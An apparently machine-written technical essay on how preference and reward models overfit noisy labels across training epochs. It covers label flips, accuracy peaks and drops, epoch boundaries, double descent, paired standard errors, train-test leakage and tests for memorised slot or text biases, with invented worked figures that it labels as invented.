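Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove guarantees about performance on new data after training on noisy preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues summarise the result as showing that moderate noise need not prevent effective learning if the data are well structured. The guarantees are for preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO, so applying them to a separate preference model requires further argument.

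Random label flips can do little harm on common types of question and still cause many mistakes on rare ones. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped at random, and a model learns about each type of question by taking the majority of the labels on similar comparisons. The majority is wrong 30% of the time with one comparison, 22% with three, and 8% with eleven. A single average accuracy would hide this difference.

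Pan and colleagues are more pessimistic, and argue that ordinary training inevitably overfits where label errors are likely. They prove that if an example's label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected training loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss on the true label plus ρ times the loss on a wrong one. This formula doesn't establish that overfitting is inevitable, because when ρ is below 50%, the prediction that minimises the combined loss still favours the true label. They also prove that their own method limits the loss on true labels, but they assume that similar texts deserve similar scores and that the loss is bounded and symmetric. Without further restrictions, the cross-entropy loss in their experiments is neither bounded nor symmetric.

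These calculations also describe averages over many labels, whereas a preference dataset usually has only one label for each pair. If that label is wrong and the model can recognise the pair, the model can lower its training loss by reproducing the error. Such labels have relatively more influence late in training, when the model already fits most of the others. Random flips can therefore leave the general preference intact in the first epoch, yet the model can still memorise the flipped labels in later ones.

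## Why does held-out accuracy peak and then fall, sometimes abruptly?

Held-out accuracy falls when further training causes more errors on new comparisons than it corrects. A gradual fall follows fairly directly from the loss, because once a preference model gets most comparisons right, wrong labels account for a growing share of the changes to its weights. An abrupt fall needs a further explanation. The best-documented case is in models that predict ad clicks, whose performance drops just as the training data begin to repeat.

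### Why wrong labels matter more late in training

Each comparison pushes the model toward the recorded winner with a strength of 1 − σ(margin), the probability that the model gives to the recorded loser. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random, and the model scores the better text higher by the same margin in every pair. Flipped labels then push the model hard, while correct ones push it only weakly because it already ranks those pairs as labelled.

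| Margin for the better text | Push from a correct label | Push from a flipped label | Flipped labels' share of the total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 69% |

The two groups of labels push the general preference in opposite directions, and they balance at a margin of about 2.2, or log(0.9/0.1). Beyond that point, the model can't lower its training loss by strengthening the general preference. It can still lower it by using details that distinguish one pair from the rest, and half of the remaining push toward doing so comes from flipped labels. (Real margins vary between pairs, and the table leaves out how far each push moves the weights.)

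Fitting a flipped label can reduce accuracy on other pairs because texts share words and features. If the breakfast answer is wrongly labeled as better than the six-minute answer, the model may fit that label partly by lowering its scores for short answers or answers that contain numbers. It can then get a held-out comparison wrong that it previously got right by a small margin.

Stern and Weinshall (2024), in *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, measured this kind of loss in image classifiers by following individual test items. They define the forget fraction as the share of test items that a model classifies correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the end of training. The accuracies are related by:

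final accuracy = accuracy at the checkpoint + share gained since − forget fraction

In the first section's invented run, held-out accuracy fell from 72% to 67% in the third epoch. For every 100 comparisons, the model could have got five wrong that it had previously got right and corrected no earlier mistakes, or got 15 newly wrong and corrected 10. Stern and Weinshall found forgetting even in classifiers whose test accuracy never fell, and more of it when models were larger or training sets were smaller. A model may therefore change many of its verdicts even when its accuracy stays level over several epochs, as it did in some of the reward-model runs.

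### Common patterns first, exceptions later

Zhu and colleagues illustrate overfitting with three options, each with its own score. The true scores are 1, 0 and 0, so option 1 beats either of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times, but with option 3 only once.

Option 1 wins about 731 of its thousand comparisons with option 2, so the fitted difference between their scores is close to the true value of 1. Option 1 is compared with option 3 only once, and option 3, the worse option, wins with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss on that comparison is −log σ(r₃ − r₁), which keeps falling as r₃ − r₁ increases, so the fitted difference grows without limit. If option 1 wins instead, the difference grows without limit in the other direction, and the model ranks the two options correctly but becomes far too confident in that ranking.

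Accuracy also peaks and then falls in this example. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all options start with equal scores, one update on the whole dataset ranks them by wins minus losses. Suppose option 3 won its only comparison. Its total is 1, while option 1's is about 461, so after that update the model correctly ranks option 1 higher and would get 73% of new comparisons between the two right. Further training reverses the order, and accuracy on these comparisons falls to 27%. The reversal happens much later than the model learns the common comparison, between options 1 and 2. With small steps of ordinary gradient descent, it takes about a hundred times as long as that pair's score difference takes to come within a tenth of its final value.

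The average accuracy would hardly change, because only one comparison in a thousand involves option 3, but the average loss could rise a lot. Zhu and colleagues prove that with more than 500 comparisons, some three-option problem has at least a 9% chance of giving a test loss as far above the best possible as one likes. For accuracy to fall noticeably, the model must fit many rare comparisons wrongly. Human preference data have many rare comparisons, since most texts appear in only a few. But a language model's scores depend on features that texts share, whereas each option in this example has a separate score, so we can't use the example to predict how large the fall would be.

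*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that image classifiers could fit completely random labels, and *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar order in pretraining, the initial training of a language model on large amounts of text. Scores on a grammar test levelled off at around update 5,000, but the researchers could not predict which passages the model would memorise until about update 10,000. They leave open whether the same order holds for noisy labels.

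However, the two kinds of learning overlap. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned language models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters and found that word-for-word memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before performance on new text peaked. Stern and Weinshall likewise conclude that image classifiers learn general patterns from clean labels and irrelevant ones from noisy labels at the same time. The peak in held-out accuracy is therefore better understood as the point where the losses overtake the gains than as the start of memorisation.

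### A drop exactly when the data repeat

*Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes models from the online retailer Alibaba that predict whether a person will click on an item. Their test performance improves gradually during the first epoch, drops sharply at the start of the second, and drops again at the start of later epochs. The researchers call this the one-epoch phenomenon. Nothing discussed so far would single out the start of the second epoch. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click.

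The models' embedding layer stores a short list of numbers for each ID, which may represent an item, a category or an age group. A few dense layers then combine these numbers into a probability of a click. Most IDs are rare. The main experiments used 10 million samples with 22 million different IDs, and each ID for an item on offer appeared 11 times on average.

Zhang and colleagues propose that training on a sample changes its embeddings so that its label is easier to predict from them. In the first epoch, the dense layers receive each sample before the model has trained on it, so they can't use this effect. In the second, the embeddings of every training sample contain information about its label left by the earlier training, and the dense layers quickly adapt to it. Predictions for test samples then get worse because their embeddings lack this information.

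Two measurements support this account. At the start of the second epoch, clicked and unclicked training samples suddenly became easier to separate by their embeddings, while the separability of test samples stayed stable. Updates to the dense layers also became much larger, but updates to the embedding layer did not.

The strongest evidence comes from freezing layers, since the two measurements show only that several things changed at the same time. After one normal epoch, Zhang and colleagues froze part of the model and kept training the rest. Performance dropped as before when they trained only the dense layers, but dropped less when they trained only the embedding layer. This supports the claim that fast changes in the dense layers cause the fall.

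Changing the number of weights or the batch size made no clear difference, nor did weight decay or dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting. The Adam optimiser was more prone to the drop than plain gradient descent. Cutting the learning rate to one ten-thousandth of its usual value or leaving out the item IDs prevented the drop, but both changes lowered peak performance. A simple logistic regression overfitted slightly, without a sudden drop.

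### Steps in the training loss of language models

Language models can produce a curve that looks like evidence of the same effect. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs. Training loss fell abruptly from about 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 after the second, with little improvement in between. Other developers had seen the same steps with different training code, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which counts against the bug that Howard and Whitaker first suspected. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) also reports similar steps, with validation loss rising after the drops.

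To test whether the model was memorising examples after a single exposure, Howard and Whitaker trained it for two epochs with the batches in the same order, raising and then lowering the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, training loss fell sharply on the batches that the model had first trained on at a high learning rate, then rose again on later batches, where the rate had been low. This is good evidence that the model still had particular batches memorised a whole epoch later.

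Whitaker's companion replication, *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, isolated the effect of repetition by comparing three passes over 5,000 samples with one pass over 15,000, at the same constant learning rate. The steps appeared only when the samples repeated.

But a step in the training loss doesn't mean that the model changed suddenly. Training software normally records the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it. In the first epoch, this is in effect a held-out loss, and in the replication the training and validation losses were about equal when that epoch ended. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) makes this point about pretraining, where a single pass is practically the same as drawing new data each time, so the model doesn't overfit. In the second epoch, the recorded loss comes from batches the model has already trained on, so the curve would drop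 at the boundary even if memorisation had built up evenly with every update.

The held-out results are mixed. In the replication, validation loss began to worsen almost as soon as the data repeated when the learning rate was higher, but not much before the third epoch when it was lower. In one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, validation loss jumped in the third epoch while a measure of how highly the model ranked the correct answer kept improving. They conclude that the model had become overconfident without getting worse at choosing, so here too a rise in loss need not mean that accuracy fell.

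Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, offer a rival explanation for some of these curves. They trained small language models and found that training loss dropped at the start of each epoch, then rose gradually until the next. They attribute this to reshuffling the data each epoch, combined with the way Adam adjusts its step sizes. After a reshuffle, the average gap since the model previously trained on a sample is half an epoch at the start of the new epoch and one and a half epochs at the end, so the model should remember the early samples better.

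The sawtooth nearly vanished when Liu and Ma kept the data order fixed, and disappeared when they drew each batch at random from the whole dataset, without epochs. They note that the pattern doesn't necessarily indicate overfitting. But the sawtooth can't fully explain Howard and Whitaker's results, because their two-epoch run used a fixed order.

### Would a preference model do the same?

A preference model could in principle learn to rely on traces of its training labels. Suppose training on a comparison leaves a trace in the model's internal states that raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. With isolated pairs, the trace doesn't help in the first epoch, because each pair is new, but in the second epoch it identifies the recorded winner in every training pair. The model can learn to rely on the trace quickly, for the same reason it can quickly learn to prefer the first slot.

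On new pairs, the trace would be noise. Suppose the model scores the better answer higher by 1 in every new pair based on the texts alone, and the trace adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model then picks the better answer 84% of the time. If the weight on the trace doubles, accuracy falls to 69%. This drop could happen within a small part of an epoch, whereas memorising exceptions one at a time would take longer.

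This account also fits the InstructGPT reward model, which overfitted within one epoch when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled comparisons from the same rankings. The same answers reappeared during that epoch, so retaining information about their earlier wins and losses helped the model predict later comparisons.

In a click model, though, each rare ID has its own embedding, which only a few samples ever update. A preference model has embeddings for tokens, most of which recur across many texts, so no single embedding can store the outcome of one comparison. Later layers would have to store it in the way they combine the tokens. Removing the rare IDs from the click models removed the drop, which is a reason to doubt that the drop carries over to ordinary text.

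However, large language models can memorise long texts very quickly. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that models with 70 billion parameters memorised roughly 5% of a set of documents word for word after one pass, and 47% or 67% after six, depending on the model. Models with one to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% on average after up to six passes. Recognising a text should be easier than reproducing it, so these figures may understate how often a model could recognise a comparison. They also make it plausible that a second epoch would harm a large preference model more than a small one, although the number of weights made no clear difference to the click models.

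NVIDIA trained a model for two epochs on ratings, then for one epoch on preferences between the same answers. Its benchmark score hardly changed during the extra epoch, even though what it retained from the ratings should have helped it predict the preferences. This is mild evidence that accuracy doesn't generally drop abruptly when a model trains on the same answers again, but any drop could already have happened during the second epoch of ratings.

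Memorisation does not always make a language model worse at its task. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on written solutions to reasoning problems for up to 32 epochs. Validation loss rose substantially, but accuracy on three benchmarks improved until the models had memorised nearly all of the training text, then levelled off. Part of the benefit seems to have come from learning to finish answers. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. A preference model only chooses between texts, so it has no comparable skill to learn from repetition.

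The layer-freezing test would be a good way to look for an abrupt drop in held-out accuracy in preference models. A developer could train a reward model for one epoch, then continue training only the upper layers or only the lower ones, testing often on held-out comparisons. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The label-trace account is a plausible explanation for the second-epoch collapse that Cohere reports, but it is an inference from a different kind of model.

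### Sudden drops with other causes

The learning-rate schedule can produce a temporary fall. In Howard and Whitaker's run with a separate cycle for each epoch, validation loss rose in the second epoch after the learning rate had climbed, then came back down as the rate fell. A developer who tested only in the middle of that epoch would have recorded a decline that a single test at the end could have missed. In the companion replication, Whitaker notes that a learning rate that falls steadily to zero can instead smooth over the boundaries between epochs and hide the steps.

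A low learning rate may also postpone the damage rather than prevent it. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that a model trained at a low rate still predicted the reference answers fairly well after 10 epochs. After 20, its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about the same as that of a model trained at ten times the rate. Test accuracy nonetheless stayed above 70%. A run that ends before the fall therefore doesn't show that its settings prevent it.

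Infrequent testing can make a gradual fall look sudden. Zhang and colleagues could tell that their drop occurred at the epoch boundary because they measured performance within epochs as well as between them. For reward models, the best comparable curves come from Zhu and colleagues, who tested after every 12,800 comparisons and don't report a sudden drop at the epoch boundary on HH.

A small test set can create a peak by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy never changes, but chance moves the measured accuracy by about one percentage point at each of ten checkpoints, independently. The highest of the ten will be about 1.5 points above the true accuracy on average, and the checkpoints after it will look like a decline. In practice, testing every checkpoint on the same comparisons makes the errors similar across checkpoints, which reduces this effect.

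Using the same comparisons also makes a real change easier to detect, because only the verdicts that changed affect the difference in accuracy. If 60 of 1,000 held-out verdicts go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by two points, with a standard error of about one point. With two separate test sets of 1,000 comparisons each and accuracy near 70%, the standard error would be about two points.

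### Can accuracy recover after falling?

In some neural networks, test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. If this happened in a preference model, held-out accuracy would peak, decline and later improve, and a developer who stopped training at the first decline could miss the best checkpoint.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, studied how label noise affects double descent. They trained image classifiers of several sizes with up to 10% of the labels randomised, repeating each condition with ten random seeds. With less than 2.5% noise, there was no double descent at any size. In their standard-sized model, noise between 2.5% and 5% produced a second fall in test error that went lower than the first. At 10% noise, the error still fell a second time but didn't return to its earlier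 minimum, so stopping early gave the better model.

*Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) describes two competing explanations for the second descent in error. One attributes it to the model's growing capacity to fit its training samples. In the other, the model learns some features quickly and others slowly. The error for each group of features falls and then rises, and the overlapping curves can produce two descents.

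Stephenson and Lee favour a version of the second explanation, in which noise mainly affects the features that the model learns quickly, while the slower ones are informative and fairly clean. When they removed the finer components of the training images, double descent disappeared, but accuracy also fell. Double descent also disappeared when they replaced the final layer's weights with an estimate of the values that unlimited training would produce, and this time test error stayed the same or fell. They count this as evidence against the capacity explanation, because the model could still fit its training data.

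Recovery can take a very long time. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained image classifiers for up to 4,000 epochs with 20% noisy labels, and only those above a certain size recovered. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the loss of language models trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens (pieces of words) had risen by 200 epochs and later fell again.

Performance may also never recover. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026) describes a customer-support recommender trained on noisy data for 200 epochs. Its validation score for ranking quality peaked at 0.743 in epoch 16 and fell to 0.290 by the end, with no recovery. Stern and Weinshall found that when image classifiers do recover, most of the test items they gain are ones they had previously got wrong, so the recovery doesn't simply undo the earlier forgetting.

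No published work seems to show epoch-wise double descent in a preference model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the reward-model runs described earlier lasted only a few epochs. Pan and colleagues allowed up to 600 epochs for a small network on top of a fixed reward model, but they used early stopping, which would usually end a run before held-out accuracy could recover.

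Noise in preference data is another reason not to count on a recovery. If all the disagreement on HH came from independent errors, the error rate would be about 25%, as calculated earlier. Early stopping already worked better for Stephenson and Lee's classifiers at 10%, though their thresholds may not apply to comparisons of text.

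## What can the gap between training and test curves show?

The gap between training and held-out accuracy can show that a preference model has memorised some of its training comparisons. It does not reliably show when memorisation starts to do harm, because the gap can widen as fast when held-out accuracy is steady as when it is falling. Only the held-out curve shows a fall, and it can also mislead if the test set is small or overlaps with the training set.

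### One run, epoch by epoch

Suppose a developer trains a reward model for five epochs, saves a checkpoint after each, and tests all five on the same 1,000 held-out comparisons. The figures are invented.

| Epoch | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Gap | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 67% | 1 point | |
| 2 | 79% | 70% | 9 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 91% | 69% | 22 points | 13 points |
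| 4 | 97% | 61% | 36 points | 14 points |
| 5 | 99% | 59% | 40 points | 4 points |

Held-out accuracy peaks at epoch 2, stays level through epoch 3, then drops eight points by the end of epoch 4.

The gap between training and held-out accuracy grows by 13 points in the third epoch and 14 in the fourth. Almost all of the growth in the third epoch comes from rising training accuracy, while held-out accuracy stays about the same. In the fourth, more than half of it comes from a sharp drop in held-out accuracy, which a developer who plotted only the gap would miss.

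If the training and held-out comparisons come from the same source, the gap estimates the share of training comparisons that the model gets right only because it trained on them, minus any that it gets wrong for the same reason. At epoch 3, that is about 22%. If the test comparisons come from another source, such as RewardBench, poor transfer also widens the gap.

### How much of this could be chance?

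The standard error of a model's accuracy p on n independent comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.4 points at 70% on 1,000 comparisons. If two checkpoints were tested on separate sets of 1,000, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 2.1 points. A drop from 70% to 69% is then half a standard error, too small to distinguish from noise. A drop to 61% is more than four standard errors, well beyond the two that researchers usually require.

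But the developer tested every checkpoint on the same comparisons, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing such results question by question. Only the verdicts that changed then count. If b verdicts go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the formula is:

paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The table applies both methods to the invented run, with invented numbers of changed verdicts.

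| Epochs compared | Change in accuracy | Size in unpaired standard errors | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Size in paired standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +3 points | 1.4 | 30 | 60 | 3.2 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 point | 0.5 | 45 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 2 and 4 | −9 points | 4.3 | 130 | 40 | 7.1 |
| 4 and 5 | −2 points | 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 |

The paired test shows that the second epoch very probably helped, which the unpaired standard errors are too large to establish. Even a one-point drop could be convincing in a paired test. If ten verdicts had gone from right to wrong between epochs 2 and 3 and none had gone the other way, the drop would be 3.2 standard errors.

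A developer who has kept only the accuracies can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025). Across many pairs of language models, the paired standard error of the difference in accuracy was usually about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. Here that would be 1.4 points, which matches the formula's result when two checkpoints disagree on about 21% of the comparisons. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run probably disagree less often, so the rule may overestimate the standard error for them.

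Wang also points out that a training curve does not show how much the results depend on which test questions happened to be chosen, because every point on it uses the same ones. The held-out curve can therefore look smooth even if a different checkpoint would have scored better on another 1,000 comparisons.

Five checkpoints form ten pairs, and a developer who reports only the most striking difference will sometimes report one that is due to chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, tests every pair and can apply Holm's correction, which raises each p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large if the two models were equally good) according to how many pairs remain to be tested. The drop between epochs 4 and 5 has a p-value of about 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Holm's correction would at least double it, so the run gives no good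 evidence that the fifth epoch made the model worse. The p-value for the nine-point drop would stay well below 0.05 after the correction.

These calculations assume that the comparisons are independent, but in preference data they often aren't. About 28 rankings of nine answers yield 1,000 comparisons, and a model that misjudges one answer can get up to eight comparisons involving it wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between questions from the same group. On three benchmarks with grouped questions, it was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary standard error. If the factor were three for the invented run, the nine-point drop would be 2.4 paired standard errors instead of 7.1, and the three-point rise would no longer be convincing.

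*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends these errors to several models tested on the same questions, as several checkpoints would be. Its statistical model assumes that questions are equally correlated in every group. Miller's formula doesn't, which helps when some rankings are more repetitive than others. A simpler option, which *evalci* offers, is to resample whole groups many times and measure how much the result varies.

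These mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Even a correct standard error describes only these five checkpoints. A second run with another random seed might peak at epoch 3, so a developer who wants to claim that two epochs suit a dataset has to repeat the training as well as the test.

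### Reading the two curves together

If training and test accuracy are both low, the model hasn't learned the preferences in its training set. Training may have been too short, the labels may be close to random, or something may be wrong with the input. For example, Stanford's guide to SHP, its dataset of preferences between Reddit comments, reports that the loss would not converge when fine-tuning on inputs longer than 512 tokens, so it advises shortening the post but not the comments. The accuracy to expect depends on the data. A three-billion-parameter model trained on all of SHP should reach a test accuracy of 72% to 73% overall, but between 65% and 80% on individual forums.

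A widening gap is no reason to stop while both curves are rising, as in the second epoch of the invented run. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) lists several common student misconceptions, including the belief that a model must be overfitting if its accuracy is higher on training data than on validation data. It found that students even more often made the mistake of diagnosing overfitting from the training loss alone, which contains no information about performance on new data.

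If the gap widens while held-out accuracy stays flat, the model is memorising without measured harm. *AI- and HPC-enabled Lead Generation for SARS-CoV-2* (2021) shows this in a network trained on 278 paragraphs to find the names of drug-like molecules. Training and validation accuracy rose together for about 50 epochs. Training accuracy then kept climbing while validation accuracy levelled off, and validation loss began to rise at about the same time.

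A flat average can hide changes that cancel out. In the third epoch of the invented run, accuracy could have risen by four points on the half of the comparisons with a clear winner and fallen by six on the close half. Stanford recommends reporting accuracy as a function of how strongly people preferred the winner, instead of as a single number. On SHP, the measure of strength is the ratio of the two comments' Reddit scores. Plotting accuracy against this ratio for each checkpoint would reveal such a change.

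If held-out accuracy falls while training accuracy rises, the model is overfitting in the strict sense. In the invented run, held-out accuracy falls by 11 points after epoch 2, so Stern and Weinshall's forget fraction for that epoch is at least 11%. If training accuracy had also fallen, unstable training would be a more likely explanation than overfitting.

### When the loss rises but accuracy holds

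In the earlier example, loss rose while accuracy stayed at 70% because every margin tripled. A few confident mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose the model again starts with 700 of 1,000 comparisons right at a margin of 1 and 300 wrong at −1, for an average loss of 0.61. After another epoch, the 700 correct comparisons have a margin of 2, and 280 of the wrong ones haven't changed. The other 20 now have a margin of −12, so each has a loss of 12. The average loss rises to 0.70, slightly above the 0.69 that guessing would give.

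Accuracy is still 70%, and the loss on 98% of the comparisons is unchanged or lower. The median loss has fallen from 0.31 to 0.13, so a developer who records both the median and the average will see that a small group of comparisons raised the average. Those 20 comparisons are also worth reading. If their labels are wrong, the model may be right to have become more confident, and the higher loss comes from errors in the test set.

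*Learning from few examples* (2022) reports that validation loss rose for most of the epochs while accuracy and AUC improved in a model that classified photographs of the retina by the patient's sex. The researchers attribute the rise to confident mistakes, which added more to the loss than the additional correct predictions removed. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) traces such overconfidence to the usual classification loss, which never reaches its minimum.

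*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a different explanation for language models. A one-billion-parameter model was trained for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss rose, but it kept improving on multiple-choice tests. Validation loss measures the probability of the text itself, whereas a multiple-choice test only requires the right option to be more probable than the others, and the difference between them kept growing. This explanation does not apply to preference models, whose loss already depends only on the difference between two scores, so confident mistakes are the better explanation for them.

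*When the Next Step Is Not One Step* (2026) describes a model that predicts what a program written in the language Go will do next. Over three epochs, its training loss fell from 0.60 to 0.01, while its held-out loss rose from 0.468 at the end of the first epoch to 0.527 and then 0.566. The paper concludes that the model memorised the training set after the first epoch. The near-zero training loss supports that, but the rising held-out loss alone doesn't show that the model got worse at picking the right step.

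Researchers disagree about which measure should define overfitting. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* calls it a mistake to use accuracy instead of loss, and Zhu and colleagues also use loss on new comparisons to identify overfitting in reward models. Stern and Weinshall's textbook definition uses accuracy. The model with 20 confident mistakes is overfitted if judged by loss but not if judged by accuracy. Accuracy may be enough for a developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better, but not for one who will train a policy on the scores.

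Held-out loss is an unreliable guide to whether policy training will over-optimise a reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models with 44 million parameters for five epochs each. The model with the highest held-out loss was not over-optimised, while some with lower losses were. However, the losses varied only slightly, so the result is weak evidence about a reward model whose loss has risen sharply.

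Checking calibration shows whether a rise in loss comes from overconfidence. Shen and colleagues point out that if a developer always records the probability the model gives to the chosen answer, every prediction above 50% is correct by construction, which hides any overconfidence in that range. They therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, and check how often the answer listed first was the chosen one.

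### How the curves can be wrong

Training software often reports the average accuracy over an epoch instead of the accuracy at its end. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017) asked on a statistics forum why a network's loss at the end of training differed so much from its loss when tested on the same data. An answer quoting the documentation of Keras, a deep-learning library, gives two reasons: the reported loss is averaged over all the batches in an epoch while the model is changing, and dropout is on during training but off during testing.

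In the invented run, the reward model's training accuracy might start at 50% and average 62% over the first epoch. At the end of that epoch, the model's accuracy is 68% on training comparisons and 67% on held-out ones. Plotting the average training accuracy would therefore show a gap of −5 points instead of 1. In the third epoch, training accuracy rises from 79% to 91%, and plotting an average of 85% would show a gap of 16 points instead of 22.

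Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, a guide to a widely used training library, describes a training accuracy averaged over the most recent logging interval. This average lags less than one taken over a whole epoch, but it may cover only a few hundred comparisons. To measure the gap more accurately, a developer can run each saved checkpoint on a fixed random sample of the training set with dropout turned off.

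Leakage between the training and test sets makes the test curve look better. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test comparisons are copies of training comparisons with the two answers in reverse order. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it does as well on the copies as on the originals.

| Epoch | Accuracy on the 800 new comparisons | Accuracy on the 200 copies | Reported held-out accuracy |
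|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 72% |
| 3 | 69% | 91% | 73% |
| 4 | 61% | 97% | 68% |
| 5 | 59% | 99% | 67% |

The peak moves from epoch 2 to epoch 3, the total fall shrinks from 11 points to 6, and the final model looks no worse than the one after the first epoch. With a pairwise judge, reported accuracy could instead fall further than accuracy on new comparisons. This will happen if the judge has memorised which slot won in each training pair, because it will then get the swapped copies wrong.

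Pairs from the same prompt leak in a similar way when they are divided between the training and test sets, as happened with the ranking. Stanford kept all the pairs from each SHP post in the same training, validation or test set. Near-duplicate questions could still have ended up in different sets, because the researchers collected the data by starting from popular posts and searching for up to 25 similar ones for each. Splitting by groups of similar posts would be safer. To keep swapped copies from leaking, the developer only has to split the data before making them.

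Tests run only at the end of each epoch can't show when during an epoch the score fell. In the invented run, testing one more checkpoint, a tenth of the way through the fourth epoch, would usually show whether the eight-point drop was steady or immediate. By then, the score would have fallen about 0.8 points in a steady decline and nearly eight in an immediate one, and the paired standard error is little more than one point. Frequent testing also lets the developer average out random variation between neighbouring checkpoints. In one of Wang's examples, on a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between two models from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, averaging across a sudden drop would blur it.

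A chance peak also inflates the reported accuracy if the developer uses the same data to choose the best epoch and to measure its accuracy. With five equally good checkpoints and independent errors of 1.4 points, the best measured accuracy would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. If shared comparisons give the errors a correlation of 0.8, the average excess would be about 0.75 points. Developers often choose among learning rates and random seeds as well, and with 60 candidates and independent errors, the average excess would be about 3.4 points.

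Choosing a checkpoint on one held-out set and reporting its result on another avoids selection bias. The molecule-finding project saved its network whenever validation loss reached a new low, then tested the saved version once on data it had set aside. The Go project had no validation set, so it kept the model from the last epoch and used its test programs only to monitor the loss. This also avoided selection bias, but the researchers couldn't stop early and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest held-out loss of the three.

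### Different causes, same curves

Even accurate curves don't show what the model memorised. A pairwise judge that has memorised which slot won in each training pair could produce the last epoch's 99% training accuracy and 59% test accuracy, and so could a reward model that has memorised which texts won. Some of the memorised labels are probably wrong, since few preference datasets are 99% correct, but the gap doesn't show how many. A known noise rate limits the training accuracy a model can reach without memorising wrong labels. A general bias toward the first slot may not produce a gap. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to change the comparisons, for example by swapping the answers, and test the same checkpoint again.

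## How can one tell which regularity was memorised?

A developer can tell which regularity a model memorised by changing one at a time and testing the model again. If a pairwise judge has memorised which slot won in each training pair, swapping the order of the answers makes it pick the answer that lost. A model that memorises wrong labels will reproduce labels that the developer flipped on purpose. If a model has memorised the layout of particular texts, rearranging their parts will change its scores. These three predictions follow from how preference models work, and the figures that illustrate them are invented.

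Each of these tests requires the developer to already suspect a particular regularity. A developer who doesn't can measure memorisation separately for each comparison, as Verhoeven and colleagues did for reward models, but this takes far more resources.

### Swapping the answers in training pairs

The developer randomly samples 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 held-out pairs. The judge reads each pair in its original order and again with the answers swapped, which also switches the correct letter. The table shows what different judges would score.

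| What the judge has learned | Training pairs, original order | Training pairs, swapped | Held-out pairs, original order | Held-out pairs, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes an answer better | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Which text won in each training pair | 99% | 99% | 59% | 59% |
| Which slot won in each training pair | 99% | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Only to pick the first slot, which holds 65% of winners | 65% | 35% | 65% | 35% |

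The developer uses the held-out pairs to detect a general bias toward one slot, which affects new pairs as much as old ones. This bias does not show in the totals if each slot holds half of the winners, so the developer should also compare pairs whose winner came first with pairs whose winner came second.

Most judges will fall between these rows, so the judge's log-odds are more informative than its accuracy. Let t be the text part in favour of the recorded winner, and s the slot part in favour of the slot where that winner stood in training. The log-odds of the recorded winner are then:

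original order: t + s

swapped: t − s

Half the sum of the two readings gives t, and half their difference gives s. If the slots are balanced and s averages 3 on training pairs but about zero on held-out pairs, the judge has memorised which slot held the preferred response in the training pairs.

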